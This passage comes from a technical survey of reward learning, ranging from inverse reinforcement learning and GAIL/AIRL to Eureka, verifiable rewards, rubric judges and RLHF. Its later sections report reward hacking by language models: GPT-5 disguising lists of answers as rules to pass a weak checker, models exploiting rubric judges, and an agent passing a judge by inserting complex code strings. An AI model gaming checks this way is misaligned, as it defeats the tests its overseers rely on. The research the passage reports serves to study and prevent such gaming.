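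This is importance sampling. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the fact that $q$ produces some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is poor if $q$ rarely produces high-reward trajectories, since those make up most of the sum. The ideal $q$ is proportional to $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))$, but that is the distribution of trajectories under the model's policy, which the computationally demanding inner loop was meant to compute.

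Finn and colleagues got round this by improving the reward and the policy together:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and record a few trajectories.
2. Update the reward, raising it on the demonstrations and lowering it on the samples, with more weight on samples that the current reward rates highly.
3. Improve the policy slightly under the new reward, and go back to step 1.

Each policy step is small, so a bad early reward can't change the policy too much. The program doesn't need the true dynamics, since it fits simple local models of the robot's movement to the trajectories it has just recorded.

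The reward is a neural network that takes in the robot's positions and speeds directly, so nobody has to list features. A reward this flexible can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties to constrain it. One favours rewards that change at a steady rate over time. The other favours rewards that rise throughout a demonstration, which suits tasks where the robot has to reach a goal.

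They tested the method on a real robot, which had to put a plate gently into a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. When the team had tried a hand-written reward for the plate task, the robot cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded on 100% of attempts with the plate and 84.7% with the almonds, while an earlier sampling method that didn't adapt $q$ succeeded on 0% and 10%. With a simpler reward in place of the network, pouring never worked.

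The learned reward worked less well than the policy. When Finn and colleagues trained new policies on the finished reward, the plate task still succeeded every time, but the success rate for pouring fell to 34%. They suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward, which is odd for a method meant to learn a reward.

Glazer and colleagues found the same problem in an easier setting. Their simulated expert did a task while moving its arm at a set speed. An agent trained alongside the reward learned to move at that speed, but a new agent trained from scratch on the final reward did not, even with the same task and target. During joint training, the reward only has to correct the current policy, so the final reward is not guaranteed to train a new agent successfully. Learning one shared reward across many different tasks helped.

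### GAIL: a classifier in place of the reward

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether anyone who only wants to imitate an expert needs to learn a reward. They proved that maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, gives a policy with the same *occupancy measure* as the expert, meaning that it visits each combination of state and action with the same discounted frequency. This amounts to feature matching with a separate feature for each combination, so a program could try to match the expert's occupancy measure directly, without learning a reward first.

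An exact match is useless with few demonstrations, because the policy would have to avoid everything the expert happened not to do. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) therefore trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the two apart. If $D(s,a)$ is its estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; E_{\pi_E}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + E_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

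Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $H$ is the causal entropy and $\lambda$ is its weight. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which is equivalent.) The discriminator is trained to classify correctly, while the policy is trained to be misclassified as the expert. In effect, the policy receives a reward of $-\log(1-D)$.

Suppose the policy at the fork starts by choosing each route half the time. The best discriminator then gives Route B a 0.59 probability of having come from the drivers and Route A 0.35. The policy receives a reward of 0.90 for B and 0.43 for A, so it shifts towards B. Once it takes B 73% of the time, the best discriminator gives both routes a probability of 0.5, so the two rewards are equal.

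Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and it matched the expert on the hardest task, a walking humanoid. It needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice. The amount was about what reinforcement learning had needed to train the expert on the true reward, which is one training run's worth instead of hundreds.

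GAIL does not recover a reward function. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a fully trained discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it can't be used to train a new policy.

### AIRL: getting the reward back

Fu and colleagues gave the discriminator a form from which a reward can be extracted. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses

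$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The program knows its own policy $\pi$, so it only has to learn $f$. When the policy has caught up with the expert, $D$ is ½ everywhere, and this forces $f$ to equal $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. At the fork that is −0.31 for Route B and −1.31 for Route A. These numbers do work as a reward, but only as a reward for doing what the drivers did. If the city dug a tunnel under the hill, Route A would still earn −1.31.

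So AIRL splits $f$ into a reward term $g$ and a shaping term built from a second function $h$:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

*Shaping* means adding $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward each time the agent moves from state $s$ to $s'$. Over a long trajectory, the discounted sum of these terms cancels to $-h(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore gives no policy an advantage over another, and demonstrations can't reveal whether the expert's reward included it. But if a learned reward for states and actions absorbs the shaping, it encodes where each action led during training. If the actions later lead elsewhere, the shaping terms no longer cancel. AIRL uses a separate term for shaping, which is meant to keep it out of $g$.

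Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ the optimal value plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does $g$.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The dynamics are *decomposable*. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect every state to every other.

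The proof also assumes that the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model and that training reaches its optimum. Even the fork fails the last condition on the list, because the junction leads to either road but no state leads to both a road and the destination. AIRL therefore couldn't distinguish a penalty on both roads from a slightly smaller penalty at the junction.

### The ant with two disabled legs

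To see whether the reward survives a change in dynamics, Fu and colleagues used a simulated four-legged "ant". They learned a reward from an expert that ran forwards on four good legs. Then they shrank and disabled the two front legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The old gait, which ran sideways, was no use in the new body. The scores are averages over five runs:

| What controlled the disabled ant | Score |
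|---|---|
| New policy, trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy, trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy, trained on a state-only reward from an adversarial version of guided cost learning | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, carried over unchanged | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn and face forwards, then crawl on its hind legs. With the alternatives, it didn't move forwards at all. GAIL had copied the expert well on the intact ant, scoring 1,358.7 to the expert's 1,537.9, so its failure was in transferring to the altered ant.

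The comparison with GAIL is a bit lopsided, because AIRL's policy was trained in the new body and GAIL's wasn't. But being able to do that training is largely the point of having a reward, and the third row shows that the training wasn't enough without a good one. AIRL's reward still fell far short of the true one. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when nothing changes between training and testing. On a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward for states and actions and 891.9 with a reward for states only.

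### Route preferences in Google Maps

Road networks have known, simple dynamics, so researchers can keep the classical algorithm if they reduce its computation enough. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes how a Google team did this for a worldwide network with 200 million states. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published application of IRL.

The team trained on 110 million trips, recorded over two weeks from people using navigation, and validated on another 10 million. The main measure counted a predicted route as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly, and the average car trip had about 100 road segments. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

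For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. This is the lower end of the headline range of 16–24%. The upper end is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine test cities, where matches rose from about 45% to 56%. The paper's abstract and Rawat and Rust's survey both describe the whole range as global, but only the lower end is. Average overlap between predicted and driven routes, a less strict measure, rose from 69.1% to 72.1% worldwide.

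"Route quality" here means agreement with the routes people actually drove. These drivers had navigation switched on, so some were presumably just following the app's directions, and their trips are weak evidence of what they would have chosen themselves.

Several simplifications made the scale possible:

- **Regions.** The team cut the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each, in parallel.
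- **A short horizon.** The program computes softmax choices only for the next few steps and assumes the best route from there on, which an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. A horizon of ten steps trained 70% faster than full maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate.
- **A smaller graph.** Merging road segments that have only one exit and splitting up complicated junctions made training 2.7 times as fast.
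- **A good start.** Training adjusted the hand-tuned baseline instead of starting from nothing.

Travel times were also fixed predictions from past traffic. Training still took 1.4 GPU-years, equivalent to running a single graphics processor for 1.4 years.

The compact reward also made the service easier to run. A policy would have to cover $4 \times 10^{16}$ pairs of locations and destinations, since there are 200 million of each. The reward needs one number per link between road segments, and Google can calculate these numbers in advance and use them in a fast route finder.

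The 360 million parameters are mostly just that, one adjustable number for each link, added to the output of a small neural network. They mattered more than the choice of algorithm, as the exact-match rates for driving in the nine cities show:

| Method | Weighted sum of features | Network plus a number per link |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Softmax at each junction, as in Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 49.9% |
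| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Short horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Every row rises by more than 4 points from left to right. The short horizon leads maximum entropy by 0.2 points (p = 0.051).

The team found that the per-link parameters tend to compensate for errors in the map, so the model's 360 million parameters shouldn't be read as a very detailed account of what drivers want. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, and the model learned a large bonus that cancelled the error. The bonus is useful to anyone driving through Nottingham, but it has nothing to do with preferences and wouldn't help with a newly built road.

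### GRACE: rewards as readable code

Nobody can check a neural network's reward by reading it. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, had a language model write the reward as a Python program instead. Other systems do this from a description of the task, but GRACE works from demonstrations:

1. The language model looks at expert trajectories and writes a first batch of reward functions.
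2. Each function gets a score for how well it separates the expert's states from a random agent's, using AIRL's classification objective.
3. The language model receives the code of a high-scoring function, with examples of states it got wrong, and rewrites it.
4. The best functions survive, and the cycle repeats for up to 100 generations.

Reinforcement learning then trains an agent on the winning reward. If necessary, the agent's own trajectories become further negative examples and the search resumes. In two of the three sets of tests this wasn't necessary, so there was no inner loop and the policy was trained only after the reward was finished.

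One of those sets was BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues gave GRACE eight demonstrations per task and GAIL 2,000, and also trained agents on the true reward. These are some of the success rates:

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open the door in a given place | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
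| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training on GRACE's reward can work better than training on the true reward because the true reward arrives only on success, while GRACE's programs can also reward progress toward it. The gap between GRACE and GAIL is harder to interpret because GAIL's discriminator received images, while GRACE's programs received a grid of object codes.

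The last three rows show new tasks that Sapora and colleagues designed because BabyAI is public and the language model may have seen its code in training. Two were so hard that agents mostly failed even with the true reward. On the third, agents succeeded less than half as often with GRACE's reward as with the true reward. The evidence that GRACE can work out an unfamiliar task is therefore weak.

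On four simulated walking and running tasks, GRACE needed about 2,000 language model calls per task. With GPT-4o writing the code, it scored 5,707 on the ant task, compared with 5,521 for GAIL and 4,308 for AIRL, each with 200 demonstrations. On the humanoid task, it scored 5,809, while GAIL and AIRL both scored about 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model doesn't work well with the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's body.

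The reward programs are still readable, though. One program, learned from people setting timers on Android phones, gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more as the correct digits are entered, and 100 when they all match. A reader can see that it never checks whether the timer is running and decide whether that matters. Mistakes are also easier to fix. For a task that involved opening two doors in order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order, and a single trajectory in which the doors were opened in the wrong order would expose the error.

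A reward function written as code needs symbolic inputs. If the program knows where a cat is, a reward for walking up to it takes one line of code. Finding the cat in a camera image takes a neural network, so Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the code call one.

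## Writing the reward by hand, as code or as an automatic check

A programmer can write the reward directly instead of inferring it from demonstrations. People can then read the objective and argue about it, and a computer can use it to score a million attempts without human input.

This approach also works for tasks that nobody can do yet. IRL needs demonstrations from people who already do the task tolerably well, so it has nothing to learn from when the task is to find an unknown proof. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, notes that for many tasks you can't easily show the right path, but you can check whether an answer is right. The model can then try its own paths, and training pushes it towards the ones that end in correct answers.

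The weakness is that training optimises the reward as written. Suppose the designer of a route planner sets the reward to minus the travel time in minutes. Route A scores −10 and Route B scores −14, so the planner sends every car along A, over the hill. Under the weights estimated earlier, 0.25 per minute and 2 per hill, A is worth −4.5 and B −3.5. The planner has a regret of 1.0 per trip, and more training won't reduce it because the planner already maximises the reward it was given. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*.

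### A formula tuned by an engineer

The traditional written reward is a weighted sum of measured outcomes, like the one at the fork. For driving, the sum needs many terms. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving, and in nine of them they could work out the reward a given drive would receive.

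One of their tests needs no training. It compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher score.

Another test finds how rare crashes must be before driving scores better than staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and takes off 20 for a crash, and every trip is 10 km long. A completed trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15, and staying parked earns 0. If a share $p$ of trips succeed, driving breaks even when

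$$10p - 15(1-p) = 0$$

so $p = 0.6$. That is three completed trips for every two crashes, or one crash every 20 km. This reward therefore favours any car that gets further than 20 km between crashes. None of the nine published rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

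One defense of low crash penalties is that a high penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty as an explicitly temporary training aid, then raising it to its true level as the driving improves.

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained with it, watched what the car did, then adjusted the weights and trained again.

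Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched people write rewards by hand. They gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score was the number of steps it spent not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

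A correct answer was easy to write, namely 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added rewards meant to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
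| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

This looks sensible as a ranking of how good each state is, but reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. The agent can collect 0.3 repeatedly by standing at the water and drinking, so under the best policy it never eats. Most participants (83%) reasoned about how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how the rewards would accumulate.

Booth and colleagues also found that people fit their rewards to one algorithm. Of 22 participants they could assess, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final one on at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is lenient, because the discarded reward had to do better on only one algorithm, possibly one the participant never used. The simulations are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the true score of the agents trained on them, once with a discount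 factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, so how well a reward worked with one discount factor was almost no guide to how well it worked with the other.

The grid is a toy problem and an hour isn't long, but a real driving reward has many more than four numbers to get wrong.

### Reward code written by a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error. Unlike GRACE, Eureka starts from a description of the task:

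1. GPT-4 receives the description and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A separate *fitness* score, such as the share of attempts that succeed, ranks the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

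Eureka runs five rounds of this from each of five fresh starts, so a single task can take 400 training runs. Somebody still has to define success by supplying the fitness score. GPT-4 adds a reward that is easier to learn from than a bare success or failure.

On 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the ones written by the tasks' expert designers on 24. (The headline figure, that Eureka "outperforms" experts on 83% of tasks, counts some where the two were about level.)

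The code is open to inspection, but somebody has to inspect it. One of Ma and colleagues' examples of an improved reward, for a robot hand turning an object, has a penalty for letting the object spin faster than 0.5. If $v$ is the speed, the penalty is

$$0.2\,e^{-5(v-0.5)}$$

This penalty is nearly 0.2 just above the limit and about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. Spinning much too fast therefore draws a smaller penalty than spinning slightly too fast, which is presumably the opposite of what the designer intended.

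*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) implements 14 methods that use a language model to design a reward over several rounds, and compares six of them with equal amounts of training. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of only the current best one, performed best overall. The other five performed too similarly to rank clearly. Of the 30 design choices tested, only four clearly helped. Later rounds of revision added little, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the language model was mainly adjusting the weights, much as engineers had done by hand.

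Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained policies. On a set of humanoid tasks, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. So the main fault was in the benchmark's hand-designed reward. In a simulated care task, a high-scoring robot scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Only two people rated the videos, but these cases are clear.

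*Causal Reward World Models* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that agents gamed 10.4% of Eureka's rewards across 20 robot-hand tasks, and that another 21.2% gave no useful learning signal.

### Checking the answer

A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, which typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with an answer key or runs a proof checker. In programming, it runs unit tests. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, learned from two such rules. One rewarded a correct final answer and the other rewarded the required format, but neither scored the reasoning itself.

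Training searches for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$E\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the correct one, and the second term is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

In a common version, the model answers each question several times, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and training makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so the questions have to be neither too easy nor too hard.

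Written rewards have done best here. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), they have driven the recent progress of reasoning models. They also don't need a person to grade each attempt. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a single training run called the verifier for Dafny, a programming language with built-in correctness proofs, about 200,000 times.

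*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an automatic check also avoids the errors of a learned reward model, which training can exploit. According to the guide, training can then fail only if the model finds an incorrect answer that passes the check.

That exception is large. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) described some trains and their cars to models, told them which trains were eastbound, and asked for a rule that explained why, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested the rule on the same trains. Some models instead answered with a list, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and so on. The list passes the check, although it explains nothing and couldn't classify a new train. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule, writing in effect that a train is eastbound if it has this particular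 car, or that one, and so on.

To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car and ran the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5-mini gave no such false answers at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All the models together gave 40 on the test's ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models trained without verifiable rewards gave none.

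To test whether the weak checker caused the shortcut, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, changing only the checker. Comparing finished models can't isolate the checker's effect, since GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. With the original checker, a gap appeared partway through training between the reward the model received and the reward it would have received after renaming, and it kept growing. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak checker caused the shortcut, though only for one type of puzzle.

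*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement about faulty checks. Some researchers hold that training is robust to them, and that any cheating was already present in the starting model. Others hold that training amplifies the cheating. The two train-puzzle runs began from the same model and ended differently, which supports amplification, at least when a checker makes the same mistake every time.

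The reward record may not show the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple case in which the right answer has 12 digits and the checker compares only the last two. A wrong answer with the correct last two digits earns the same reward as the right answer, so telling them apart requires another check.

### Rubrics and written principles

Most questions people put to a language model have no answer key. A *rubric* is a checklist for marking an answer, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets each item. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward is the weighted share of items met:

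$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A language model wrote 7 to 20 items for each question, working from a reference answer, and labelled each one. Essential items had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. A verifiable reward is the special case with one item.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that the sum lets easy items make up for a critical one. For example, a rubric might have one essential item, two important items and two optional ones, with a total weight of 3. An answer that meets all but the essential item scores 0.67, while an answer that meets the essential item and one important item scores only 0.57.

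Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, a model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when the judge had no rubric and 31.7% when it had only the reference answer. But the rubric's weights then no longer determine the mark, so the reward is harder to inspect.

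Writing one list of general principles, such as "the response is concise", and using it for every question takes less work than writing a rubric for each question. Gunjal and colleagues found that the single list did worse, because it leaves out criteria specific to each question.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in that training and also marked the results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show why this matters. They trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models check the judge's marking. Early in training, the three unanimously rejected 39% of the items for which the model had newly gained credit, rising to 65% by the end. About a third of the wrong credits were for items that asked for two things when the answer contained only one. On HealthBench, the model peaked at step 200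 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

With a stronger judge, the share of newly awarded credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 21%. But better marking couldn't fix flaws in the rubrics. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they were given the rubric and the original model when they weren't. Training had made answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including things, so a longer answer had more chances to score.

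Judges can also fail in cruder ways. In *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, an agent in training learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its output, which caused the judge to pass it wrongly. Adding a style check stopped this.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

People write a reward with particular situations in mind, as Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues note in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). If the designer who wrote "minus minutes" was thinking of a flat city, we can't infer anything about hills from the missing hill term. Their method therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, much as IRL treats a demonstration.

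Let $\tilde\theta$ be the weights the designer wrote, $\theta$ the weights they intended, and $\tilde M$ the setting they had in mind. Let $\mu(\tilde\theta)$ be the average feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that setting. The designer is Boltzmann-rational, and so tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde\theta \mid \theta, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\beta\,\theta\cdot\mu(\tilde\theta)\right)$$

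Bayes' rule turns this round to give the probability of each intended reward:

$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\theta\cdot\mu(\tilde\theta)\right)}{\sum_{\theta'}\exp\left(\beta\,\theta\cdot\mu(\theta')\right)}$$

The sum runs over all the rewards the designer could have written.

The reward "minus minutes" can be strong evidence about the hill weight or no evidence at all, depending on the setting the designer had in mind. Suppose the time weight is known to be 0.25 and the hill weight is equally likely to be 0 or 2. In a flat city every route has zero hills, so the hill weight never affects the formula and the odds stay at 50:50. But suppose the designer had the hilly fork in mind and could have written a reward that leads to either route. If they wrote "minus minutes", which leads to A, the probability that hills don't matter rises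 to 73% with $\beta = 1$ and 99% with $\beta = 5$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handled the remaining uncertainty by having the program plan for the worst case among the plausible rewards. If hill weights of 0 and 2 are still equally likely, A is worth −2.5 or −4.5 and B is worth −3.5 either way, so the program takes B. B is 1 point better than A if the weight is 2, and 1 point worse if it is 0.

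"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The designer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the written reward had to get a robot to a target while keeping it off the grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had never considered. A robot that followed the reward literally would drive through any lava on its route. With inverse reward design and worst-case planning, the robot entered lava much less often, even when it had no lava detector and its only input for each square was a list of 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. Inference became harder for inverse reward design because the written reward now depended on the classifier's labels, while the method was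 still fitting a weighted sum of the 50 raw numbers.

The method takes a lot of computation, because the sum in the denominator requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' shortcuts treats the written reward as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in the design setting, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them. The method also needs a description of that setting, and features that can express the true reward. Worst-case planning can also make a robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including an unexpected pot of gold as well as the lava.

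The designers in Lavaland were simulated, but Booth and colleagues' results with human participants give the central assumption some support. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of participants had written a reward that worked, compared with only 47% when the two were in opposite corners. Many people had evidently written a reward that worked only in the easy layouts.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes another approach, in which a program searches for environments the designer forgot, where the current reward may fail, so that the designer can revise it. With simulated designers, this led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. In one driving example, the useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the designer's reward made the self-driving car crash.

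## Learning a reward from people's comparisons

People may be able to say which of two attempts at a task is better even if they can't perform the task or write a reward function for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such comparisons to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nobody could have demonstrated a backflip in that body, and it is unclear what formula would reward one, but people can easily recognise a good backflip in a short video.

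Contractors also judged quickly, taking 3 to 5 seconds over a typical pair of clips. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) make the same case for language models in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. They argue that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one, and that collecting written answers at scale is far too expensive.

Comparisons can also cover behaviour that no expert would produce. Records of competent drivers contain no trips along a footpath, so they offer little direct evidence of how bad such a trip would be. If a learner drives on a footpath, a person can compare that attempt with an ordinary trip. Since the person only has to judge the attempts, the learner can become better at the task than the person is.

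### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual behavioural model for comparisons comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{\exp r(\tau_1)}{\exp r(\tau_1) + \exp r(\tau_2)} = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

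This is the Boltzmann-rational rule with two options and $\beta = 1$. Under the weights estimated earlier for the fork, Route A is worth −4.5 and Route B −3.5. The gap is 1 point, so the model predicts that people shown both trips will prefer B 73% of the time. Gaps add up, so if people prefer B to A 73% of the time and a third route to B equally often, the model predicts that they will prefer the third route to A 88% of the time.

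To fit a reward, a program minimises the sum of $-\log P$ over the recorded preferences. If B's reward is 1 point higher than A's, each vote for B adds 0.31 to this sum and each vote for A adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 people choose B, a gap of about 1 point gives the lowest total.

### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the comparisons into a policy:

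1. **Sample.** The current policy produces pairs of trajectories. For a language model, these are two answers to the same prompt.
2. **Compare.** A person picks the better one of each pair.
3. **Fit.** The reward model learns to give the preferred trajectory a higher number.
4. **Optimise.** Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward model's output. The cycle can then start again with fresh samples.

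For language models, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations usually comes first and supplies the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The fourth step then maximises

$$E\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The second term is the same penalty for drifting from the starting model that appears in training on verifiable rewards. It has an extra purpose here, because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from.

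Suppose the starting policy takes each route half the time, and $\lambda = 1$. Leaving that policy unchanged scores −4. Always taking B gives a reward of −3.5 minus a penalty of 0.69, for a total of −4.19. The best policy takes B on 73% of trips and scores −3.88. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best share of trips on B rises to 88%.

RLHF became well known after a 2022 result. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

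### The 2017 experiments

Akrour and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons in 2012 and 2014, on small problems with features chosen by hand. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made the same basic approach practical for neural networks and much harder tasks.

The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds. They could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. The program trained three reward models and averaged their outputs. It also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so it never predicted a preference with more than 95% probability.

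On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Agents trained on human feedback outperformed the standard algorithm on a racing game, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, but they never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, although the researchers did the judging.

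Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. People labelled less than 1% of the agent's experience, because the reward model supplied rewards for the rest.

When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

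### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning run that is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on the comparisons directly. (They write $\beta$ for the penalty weight $\lambda$.)

The derivation starts from the objective above. For a given reward, the policy that maximises it is

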